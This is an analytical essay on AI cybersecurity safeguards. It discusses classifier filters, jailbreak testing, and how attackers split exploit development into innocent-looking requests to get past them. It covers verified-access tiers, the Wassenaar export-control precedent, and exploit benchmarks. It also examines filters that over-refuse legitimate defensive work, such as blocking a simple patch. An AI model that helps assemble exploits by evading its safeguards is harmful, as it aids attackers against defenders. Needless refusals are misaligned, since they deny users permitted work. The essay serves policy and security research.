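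OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new techniques found some that drew out help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has added mitigations. Its attackers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Four private testing companies, which could see which layer had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor. The published results support that for disguised requests, but they all come from OpenAI or from testers working with it.

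### Why refusal rates say little about fragments

The main objection to this evidence is that it doesn't measure resistance to splitting. The 91.5% is the share of harmful requests that Astra correctly refused. Judging by its text alone, a well-chosen fragment is a request that Astra should answer. A model could therefore refuse 100% of the test prompts and still answer every fragment of a split exploit. Better refusals might even push more attackers towards splitting, because disguised requests for a whole exploit would no longer work.

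Adding layers doesn't help much if they all check the same text. Defence in depth relies on one layer catching what another misses, but letting an innocent-looking fragment through isn't a mistake at any layer. A passage Willison quotes explains the Fable 5 bypass the same way: "The prompts worked because they were defensive requests." More layers would help if they had more information, such as context across conversations, which OpenAI says Astra's safeguards now handle better.

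The developers' argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on stopping every fragment. Attackers who have to split their work can no longer leave a model to spend two days building an exploit alone, and that may be enough to stop people who lack the skill to do the model's work themselves. The published refusal figures don't indicate whether it would also stop experts.

OpenAI already has most of what it would need to measure how much permitted requests help skilled people develop exploits. For self-harm and violence, it tests models on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. For cyber jailbreaks, it checks whether they produce a working exploit. It could combine the two by giving skilled testers a hard target, letting them ask only questions that the safeguards permit, and comparing their results with those of similar testers who had only an older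 model.

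## The case that screening code requests hurts defenders more than attackers

Many security researchers think the filters mostly slow down defenders. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon paper, treats finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix as a single loop that defenders run every day. In her Luta Security post, she calls this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security.

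The next premise is that a prompt that helps repair code can also lead someone to a critical flaw. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, makes this point in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, a French summary of TechCrunch's reporting. He goes further than Moussouris by also defending requests to exploit a bug, which he says can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. If he is right, a filter that allowed every repair request but blocked exploits would still hinder defenders.

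The researchers, including Moussouris, also say that developers can't remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares the problem to medicine, where doctors can't learn to treat poisonings without also learning how to poison.

The comparison is a good argument against trying to build a model that doesn't know how to attack, but a weaker one against filters, which restrict access to the model's knowledge without removing it. Medical schools teach doctors about poisons, but governments still control who may practise medicine. The case against filters therefore depends on the researchers' last premise, that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Moussouris expects many foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match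 Fable and Mythos within months. She concludes that restrictions harm defence without impeding attackers.

### Who bears the cost

Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat and founded the conference Offensive AI Con, says that answers are inconsistent and limits change almost daily, even in the programmes that give approved researchers looser restrictions. Researchers spend time negotiating with the model that they could spend analysing a flaw. According to Begeek, he says this drives serious researchers to downloadable models such as the Chinese GLM, which they run on their own machines without approval or limits on use. He would prefer more open access, with penalties for people who abuse it.

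Security researchers may also have reasons other than filters to leave cloud models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, finds the approval programmes patronising, but he would keep his team's vulnerability research and exploit writing on local models anyway. He worries that a sensitive flaw might leak from the cloud or end up in a future model's training data.

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Robinson's *The HuggingFace Hack*, the company said that strict cyber guardrails had kept it from using public models from Western developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents were OpenAI's own, and Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) notes that OpenAI was deliberately running them without cyber guardrails in an internal evaluation. So the guardrails hindered the victim and not the attacker.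 The case is unusual, because ordinary criminals can't switch off OpenAI's filters. Anthropic also lists incident response among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should leave alone. For that model, a block of this kind would be a mistake rather than policy, but it would still hinder a victim during an attack.

The researchers' argument has a weak point, which is that defenders can switch models too. If open-weight models are good enough for attackers, they should also be good enough for blocked defenders, who then lose little. If they aren't good enough, the filter hurts defenders more, but it also hinders attackers.

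Screening burdens defenders more than attackers only if attackers can switch to other models more easily, which they probably can. A chief executive quoted by SC Media points out that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Aspen Digital describes worries about supply chains and counterintelligence among the people who use them. A bank might forbid its staff to run such a model on its source code, while a criminal gang has less reason to worry about those risks.

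Mark Dowd, a well-known figure in the field, also objects to large private companies deciding on their own what security research is acceptable. More accurate classifiers wouldn't resolve this objection, because even a perfect classifier would still enforce its owner's rules. Public rules might, but security researchers have had bad experiences with those too.

### The Wassenaar precedent

Moussouris compares the Fable 5 controls to an earlier attempt to regulate hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement under which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In response, Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the control lists in 2013, as Hinck explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls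 on Surveillance Tools* (2018).

The definition of intrusion software covered software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. The software also had to either extract data or change a program's normal path of execution so that the program would run instructions from outside. Many exploits do the latter. The controls applied to the systems that operated or communicated with intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. The drafters were targeting companies that sold surveillance kits to governments.

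The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software covered defenders' tools because it described what code does, not what people use it for. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye said their protective products fitted the definition, since these also hook into a system and modify its code. Proofs of concept fell under "technology for the development" of intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, it said any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national could need a licence. Moussouris argues in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread worldwide in 2017, by days or weeks.

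The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal after a flood of objections, and the United States went back to the other members to change the text. It failed in 2016. In December 2017, with Moussouris as one of its technical experts, it won several changes:

- The controls on software now covered only products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, where they had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it.
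- Software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator became exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or to the response to cyber incidents, though governments kept the right to check that people were complying.

Hinck doubted this was enough, because the broad definition remained and might still cover legitimate tools used for other purposes. The United States issued a rule based on the new text in October 2021, with a licence exception for authorised cybersecurity exports, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 21, 2021* (2021). International Trade Insights reports that the department then moved the starting date to March 2022, more than eight years after the original controls.

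The Wassenaar precedent fits the June 2026 order closely. Both were export controls that treated sharing with a foreign national as an export, and both restricted defenders whom the government did not want to restrict. The precedent fits filters less well. A classifier that reads the text of a request has the same problem as the old Wassenaar definition, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. But a company can retrain a classifier in weeks, while Wassenaar's members took four years to agree on better wording. And when Fable 5 blocks a programmer, a weaker model answers straight away, whereas an exporter has to wait for a licence.

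There is also less evidence of harm than the story suggests. Moussouris describes what could have happened to the WannaCry response, and the United States had not put the 2013 controls into force at the time. By her account every other member had, but neither she nor Hinck gives an example of a response that a licence delayed. The members kept the controls and exempted defensive activities, which supports making exceptions for defenders more than it supports dropping restrictions. A filter would struggle to apply the same exemption, because it can't tell from a request whether the person is preparing a vulnerability report or an attack.

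### Whether attackers have other models

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, with difficulty ranging from technically minded beginners to experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

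The other tests used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main test has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

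AISI's estimate supports Moussouris's "within months" for models up to early 2026. Safeguards barely hindered AISI, and a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and filters like Fable 5's exist because of that jump.

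The developers' reply to the researchers relies on the same gap. Many models can find common flaws, but this doesn't show that they can find the rarest ones. Anthropic says it wants to withhold those rarest flaws and automatically generated exploits.

A later test of an open-weight model supports this reply, at least for exploits. American and British government testers ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. NIST reports that it scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the last stage of the test, while TechInformed reports that the strongest comparison models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Attackers can therefore use Kimi K3 for exploit development without any resistance from the model, but it can't yet finish the hardest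 work.

Even Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and a prominent critic of the June order, accepts that there is a gap between models. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains, although the open letter he led called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good".

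Critics can cite Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), which points out that AISI found GPT-5.5, already generally available, comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The first point shows that Anthropic can't withhold the ability on its own, but GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can filter it too. Aisle's result is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone reproducing a published result already knows that there is a flaw to find.

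Kimi K3 also completed an attack on one of the simulated networks, although that network had no defenders and its designers had deliberately included a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that closed models' lead is now more in sustaining long operations reliably than in security knowledge. Attackers can supply some of that persistence themselves, so the lag may be shorter for a skilled team than for someone who wants the model to do everything.

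### What a delay of a few months is worth

If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Schneier thinks having AI companies monitor prompts could gain "a few months at best", which is close to AISI's figure. He dismisses a delay that short, while AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar.

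The value of a lead over attackers depends on how fast defenders can work. Suppose a software maker needs one month to find its worst flaws with a new model and one month to fix them, and its customers take three more months to install the fixes. With a seven-month lead, they finish two months early. With a four-month lead, some customers are exposed for up to a month. Neither lead helps protect equipment that nobody updates.

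Many people in the field think defenders are too slow. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security leaders say that AI already finds bugs faster than anyone can fix them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from attackers. But if defenders are slow, they also have reason to want more time. A model developer can repeat the delay with each new generation, so defenders might keep a lead of a few months for as long as closed models stay ahead.

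Filters only provide this lead if attackers can't get around them. If a skilled attacker can get most of the same help from Fable 5 by splitting the work into ordinary coding requests, they don't have to wait for an open-weight model.

Filters also limit what defenders can do before attackers are able to find the same flaws. In half a year, open-weight models may be able to find the flaws that Fable 5's classifiers try to withhold. Project Glasswing's partners can search for them now with Mythos 5, and everyone who uses the partners' software benefits from the fixes. But a company outside the programme can't use Anthropic's best model to search its own code for them until attackers are about to have the same ability.

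## The case for verifying users instead of judging requests

A company like that could prove who it is and show that it owns the code. On a third view of safeguards, developers should ask for this proof. If attackers and defenders send the same requests, developers can't tell them apart by reading the requests more closely, but they might by knowing who is asking and under whose authority.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out the principle of widening access based on who is using a model and how. Both large developers now run such schemes, which check users' identity fairly thoroughly but their authority much less.

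### How the schemes work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply for an invitation. In April, OpenAI began extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often.

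OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much the answer to a request can depend on the user's account. In its example, an unverified user who asks for a proof of concept for a published vulnerability gets a refusal or a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks for affected versions, while a verified user gets the proof of concept. If the verified user then asks to try it on a live system, GPT-5.5 refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group, will do it.

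In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the separate filters, but the model itself still refused, so verifying users barely raised the completion rate until OpenAI also gave them a differently trained model. The test left out the defensive work that Blue is meant for, such as analysing malware.

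Anthropic began with two schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations the Mythos models, starting with about 40, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program took applications from other security professionals but covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic later combined the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026). The table below gives both companies' tiers as of late 2026.

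| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol, for malware analysis, incident response and testing patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Penetration testing and exploit development, with special cyber models and fewer refusals on Astra |
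| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Government ID or business registration, a description of the work, multi-factor login | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming that vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, background checks, controlled devices | Penetration testing and exploit development |
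| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government, stricter device controls | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Some uses are forbidden at every level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user doesn't own or have explicit permission to test, and bars members from reselling their access.

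Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access differently. Anthropic lets verified individuals use Mythos 5.1 but allows only organisations to use it for exploit development. OpenAI loosens the safeguards for individuals mainly on its less capable models. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's first testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and Blue members were to follow. By late November, Red members had looser safeguards on Astra, but OpenAI still applied the standard ones to most Blue members.

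Verified access has helped defenders find flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The total comes from a survey of some partners, who classified their findings in different ways, and it does not measure how many flaws they have fixed.

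### What the Codex rerouting showed about the burden

OpenAI's first attempt to combine filters with verification was harder on ordinary programmers. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers detected signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at security work. The classifiers could also mistake unrelated programming for an attack. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message when a request was rerouted.

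Users of the affected accounts could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, so a programmer wrongly flagged by a classifier might have to prove their identity to get back a tool they already used. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and wanted very few people to need to join. It acknowledged that joining "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

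That plan assumes that verification is too burdensome to demand of everyone whose work sets off a filter, so it returns most users to having each request judged separately, which verification was supposed to improve on. The change helps a wrongly flagged programmer, who loses one answer instead of access to the model. But it also helps an attacker who splits up the work, because one suspicious fragment no longer puts the rest of the account's requests at risk.

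OpenAI wrote "in most cases", and its stricter treatment of high-risk Astra accounts is an exception. Individuals who want verified access now need a paid plan and a physical security key as well as an identity check, which is more than they needed in February. Existing members had until 1 October to comply.

### Whether verification stops splitting

Verification controls who can use a more permissive version of the model. Everyone else still uses the general model, where a filter judges their requests. If an unverified attacker can assemble an exploit from answers the general model gives to anyone, restricting the permissive version to verified users doesn't prevent the attack.

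Both companies let unverified users do a lot of useful work. Anthropic says its general models can still review code, patch known issues and find vulnerabilities in source code the user owns, but anyone can download an open-source project and present it as their own. OpenAI's standard access includes secure code review and patching. An attacker would probably use tasks like these for many of their fragments, and the Amazon researchers' request to fix code was one such task.

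Anthropic has tested its access tiers, but not against splitting. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense access, they blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate for the model with no safeguards.

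The tiers therefore work as designed on requests for a whole operation. But neither the 50 blocks nor Astra's refusal rate shows how much an unverified user could assemble from permitted answers.

Verification could still make splitting harder indirectly. Once security professionals have another way to do their work, a developer can block more ambiguous requests from everyone else while hindering defenders less, which weakens the premise that blocking fragments would burden legitimate users too much. Anthropic appears to be taking this approach already, since it says the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work.

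But people who aren't security professionals also fix security bugs. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Under Anthropic's rules, he shouldn't need verification to patch a known issue, so the block was probably a classifier error. It also came too late to stop an attacker in his position from learning about the flaw, and prevented only the repair.

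If a filter blocked enough ordinary requests to stop people from splitting up exploit development, many engineers like him would need to apply for verification. The AI developer would then have to verify a large share of all programmers, which OpenAI said in February it wanted to avoid.

Another approach depends less on trusting the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to the model poses the greatest danger, and that users who receive only finished outputs pose much less risk. In Claude Security, a product for business customers, Mythos 5 scans a codebase and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't give Mythos 5 follow-up instructions through the scan, so they can't lead it from a flaw to an exploit one question at a time. But they do learn where the flaws are, and a skilled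 attacker who scanned someone else's code could use another model to develop an exploit.

### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is worth stealing because a thief with Red access could ask for a whole exploit without splitting it into smaller requests. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse, and accepts those risks because it wants to equip defenders before attackers use AI at scale.

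Both companies have made it harder to steal access. OpenAI requires a physical key, so a stolen password isn't enough to enter an individual's account. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it also bans long-lived keys in the Defense tier. However, Anthropic relies on organisations' own statements that some of these controls are in place.

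None of this prevents misuse by the rightful owner. A penetration tester with real certifications and a clean background check can still attack a company that never hired them. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams in the Red Team tier to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The applicant confirms this once, but the model's targets may change every day. OpenAI wrote in May that widening access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether the work is authorised, which suggests that it could not yet check these well.

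Monitoring therefore has to cover what verification can't establish. An approval email that one user published, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application and reserves the right to withdraw them. Enforcing that limit requires monitoring the account after approval. Neither company appears to have published figures on how often verified accounts are stolen or misused.

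### What researchers object to

Independent researchers' complaints include the wait for approval. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. It later set targets of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, but warned that high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. Two days is tolerable for planned work but far too slow during an attack. Forkast reports that Hugging Face was blocked in the middle of its July breach and switched to the open-weight GLM 5.2. Approval helps in an emergency only if the victim has applied beforehand, which a small company may not think to do.

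Some users also object to handing over identity documents. The ./techtipsy engineer doubts that a company can keep a copy of his passport safe. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, whose data retention policies users have criticized, according to SC Media. Anthropic says Persona holds the documents and selfies, may use them only for verification and to improve fraud prevention, and must delete them on a schedule that Anthropic sets. These restrictions don't remove the risk of a breach.

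The dispute over data retention is harder to settle. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars (Antipov, 2026, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*), so researchers don't want an AI company to store their work. But without records, the company can't easily tell whether a verified user is still doing what they described. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations with zero data retention.

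Anthropic has since softened this. The engineer wrote in November that applicants lose any retention exemption, but by then organisations exempted for the Fable or Mythos models could keep theirs for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the records in their own cloud. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero retention, which is a separate arrangement.

Approval doesn't end the inconsistent answers that Chris Thompson complained about either. Both companies acknowledge that approved users may still be blocked by mistake, and both let them report it. OpenAI has also retrained its models in response. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed far more of the advanced requests than GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3%, but that improvement is available only to Red organisations, a status independent researchers can't apply for.

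Some researchers will be refused whatever documents they provide. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI said in April that it wanted clear, objective criteria because it didn't think it should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". But its current criteria include the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves much to OpenAI's judgement.

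## Which tasks bug fixing and exploit development share

People without verified access can still ask a general model for help with ordinary maintenance. How far an attacker gets that way depends partly on how much of writing an exploit is also part of fixing a bug. The second premise of the argument against request screening is that every fragment matches something legitimate programmers ask for. This is easier to believe of a request to explain a crash than of a request to defeat a browser's defences.

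### One bug from report to repair

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became public in April 2014, along with its fix. OpenSSL let one computer send another a "heartbeat" message to check that their connection was still open. The message contained some data and a number giving the data's length, and the other computer sent the data back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the data's actual length, so if the number was too large, OpenSSL read past the end of the message and returned whatever came next in memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time.

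A maintainer who receives a report of this bug would go through roughly the following steps. The regression test near the end is one that programmers keep and rerun to check that an old bug hasn't come back.

| Step | What the maintainer learns | What the same fact tells an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | The report is right, and versions from the previous two years have the flaw | Which servers to look for |
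| Find the cause | The code never compares the stated length with the data that arrived | The sender decides how much memory comes back |
| Check whether outside input can reach it | Anyone who can connect to the server can reach it | No password or account is necessary |
| Judge the severity | The memory may hold passwords and encryption keys, so installing the update is not enough | What there is to steal |
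| Write a patch | Ignoring messages that state too great a length closes the hole | Servers without the patch lack this check |
| Write a regression test | The new version ignores a message with a false length | The same message still works on old versions |
| Look for similar bugs | OpenSSL's code for a related protocol has the same mistake | There is a second way in |

An attacker could learn everything in the right-hand column by asking the maintainer's questions. In her Luta Security post, Moussouris lists explaining why a fix matters among the things defenders need from a model, but even that request amounts to asking what an attacker could do if the bug weren't fixed.

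Heartbleed's severity was the hardest of these points to settle by reading the code. Cloudflare, which runs servers for many websites, at first doubted that anyone could use the bug to get a server's private encryption key. It put a vulnerable test server online and invited people to try, and some of them got the key within a day.

A proof of concept for Heartbleed was already close to an exploit because the leaked memory was itself the harm. Many other memory bugs let an outsider overwrite memory, and someone who can only crash a program that way may still be far from controlling it.

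AI agents can now do much of this routine themselves. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 920 known vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. In one run, an agent found a function in the image-processing program GraphicsMagick that wrote past the end of its memory. The agent made a small image file that triggered the fault, then revised its patch until the fault was gone and the project's tests passed. It had only the code and the tools to build it, so it had to find the flaw and repair it as parts of one job.

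### What a patch gives away

Anyone can compare a program's versions before and after a security update, and the changed lines often show what the flaw was and where. The Heartbleed patch added a length check, so a reader could see at once that the old version lacked one.

Comparing the code before and after a patch saves a lot of searching. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the median project has about 613,000 lines of code, while the median patch changes seven lines in one file. When a company keeps its source code private, the comparison is slower but still possible, because people can compare the compiled programs instead.

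Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, treat finding the faulty lines as little more than reading, since the models have the patch. In their main test, all nine models found the faulty lines for at least 38 of the 41 bugs. An editor at SANS (2026), a security training organisation, warns that attackers already use AI to work backwards from fixes. Anthropic cites the same risk as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation on Fable 5.

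A filter can't do much about requests to compare two versions of a program, because administrators ask what an update changed before they install it, and programmers ask the same about each other's work every day.

Defenders also have a reason to look for ways around a patch. *CyberGym* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found 18 past patches that had not fully fixed their bugs. Shi and colleagues found that a few of the AI-written patches only added a check where the program crashed, without fixing the underlying mistake. To catch this, a maintainer has to look for other ways to trigger the bug, as an attacker reading the same patch would.

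### Why defenders need proofs of concept

Shi and colleagues grade their agents' repairs by running the proof of concept before and after the patch, as a maintainer would. Defenders also use proofs of concept to decide what to fix first. SANS reports that in July 2026 the Linux kernel team published 432 vulnerability notices in two days, while one Oracle update fixed more than 1,400 flaws. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to prioritise updates by risk. To do that, agencies need to know which flaws an attacker could use, and a written description often doesn't make this clear.

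One SANS commentator calls picking and choosing among patches a dangerous game and wants organisations to install all of them automatically. Organisations that did this would need fewer proofs of concept to set priorities, but the programmers writing the patches would still need them.

A proof of concept also only partly establishes how severe a bug is. As Cheng and colleagues point out, it shows that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not that they can do harm with it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how misleading a proof of concept can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from a five-line script that crashed only a debugging version of Chrome's V8 engine. On the ordinary version, the script produced a harmless error message, so a maintainer might have given the bug the lowest priority. GPT-5.4 still turned the bug into an exploit when several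 of V8's usual protections were switched off, but failed when they were on.

### Same skill, same words or same output

People who say that attack and defence are the same work may be making any of three different claims.

They may mean that the skill is the same, so that a model good at repairing software will also be good at attacking it. If so, a developer can't build a model that is good only at defence. But a filter might still detect requests for an attack. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to write exploits with OpenAI's normal filters switched on. The filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the model had used a single tool, and the rest failed. With the filters off, the same model exploited 120 flaws. The filters worked because the requests openly asked for exploits.

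People who say that bug fixing and exploit development share a task may mean that the request is the same. A maintainer and an attacker can paste in the same crash report and ask what caused it, and a filter that checks only those words has to treat both alike. Either person could make the same request at nearly every step in the Heartbleed repair.

The same request can produce more or less dangerous answers, however. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one known flaw to exploit, but the agents often used a different one they found while working. That happened in 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 successful break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Similarly, a programmer who asks about one bug may learn of a worse one nearby, which a filter can't predict from the question.

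Saying that bug fixing and exploit development share tasks may also mean that they produce the same output. A regression test that triggers the old flaw is useful to both defenders and attackers, however the request was worded. A classifier that checks answers could block the test, but it would then block a normal part of repairing software. The Amazon researchers got similar knowledge from Fable 5 by wording their requests differently. A complete exploit is also useful to both a penetration tester and a criminal, but a request for one doesn't look like routine maintenance.

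The case against screening requests one at a time depends on bug fixers and exploit developers making the same requests. Showing that they use the same skills doesn't establish this. Showing that they want the same output doesn't either, because a filter can block an explicit request for an exploit even if some defenders want one too.

### Where the overlap gets weaker

*ExploitBench* shows roughly where a maintainer's work ends. After triggering a bug in V8, a model has to gain some control over memory inside the engine's sandbox, a barrier meant to confine the damage from such bugs, then reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally run its own code. For six of the nine models, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in the main test.

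| Model | Triggered the bug | Some control inside the sandbox | Some access outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues report 21 exploits for Mythos Preview, a total that includes runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. Triggering the bugs was difficult for the weakest models, and Haiku 4.5 triggered only five.

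A maintainer has to trigger a bug to confirm it, but rarely has to exploit it. If the bug is a missing check, the maintainer has to add the check whether or not an attacker could have used the bug to escape the sandbox. The maintainer's test also runs on a known version of the program, on the maintainer's own machine, and only has to fail before the fix and pass after it.

Little of the work of making an exploit reliable helps repair the bug. An exploit has to work on someone else's machine, where the layout of memory changes from one run to the next. *ExploitBench* therefore gives credit for control over memory only if the exploit achieves it in three runs with different layouts. Cheng and colleagues add that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable to people who buy and sell exploits.

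Protections make the difference larger, because understanding a flaw is not enough to get past them. Wang and colleagues first ran their 898 tasks with standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on. Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models had 38 successes between them with the defences off and none with them on.

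Some defenders need the last stages of exploit development. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each V8 bug in the benchmark, even though all the bugs are already patched, and people who design protections need to know what gets past them. But this is specialist work, so a filter that blocked it would affect far fewer people than one that blocked debugging, and verification could give many of those specialists access.

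Bug fixing and exploit development probably overlap through more of the process in other kinds of software. *CyberGym-E2E* covers only memory bugs in C and C++ programs, and leaves out web application flaws and logic errors. If a login page lets people in without a password, whoever finds the flaw can use it immediately, with no sandbox to escape. A maintainer testing the repair would attempt the same login as an attacker.

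### Whether the abilities rise together

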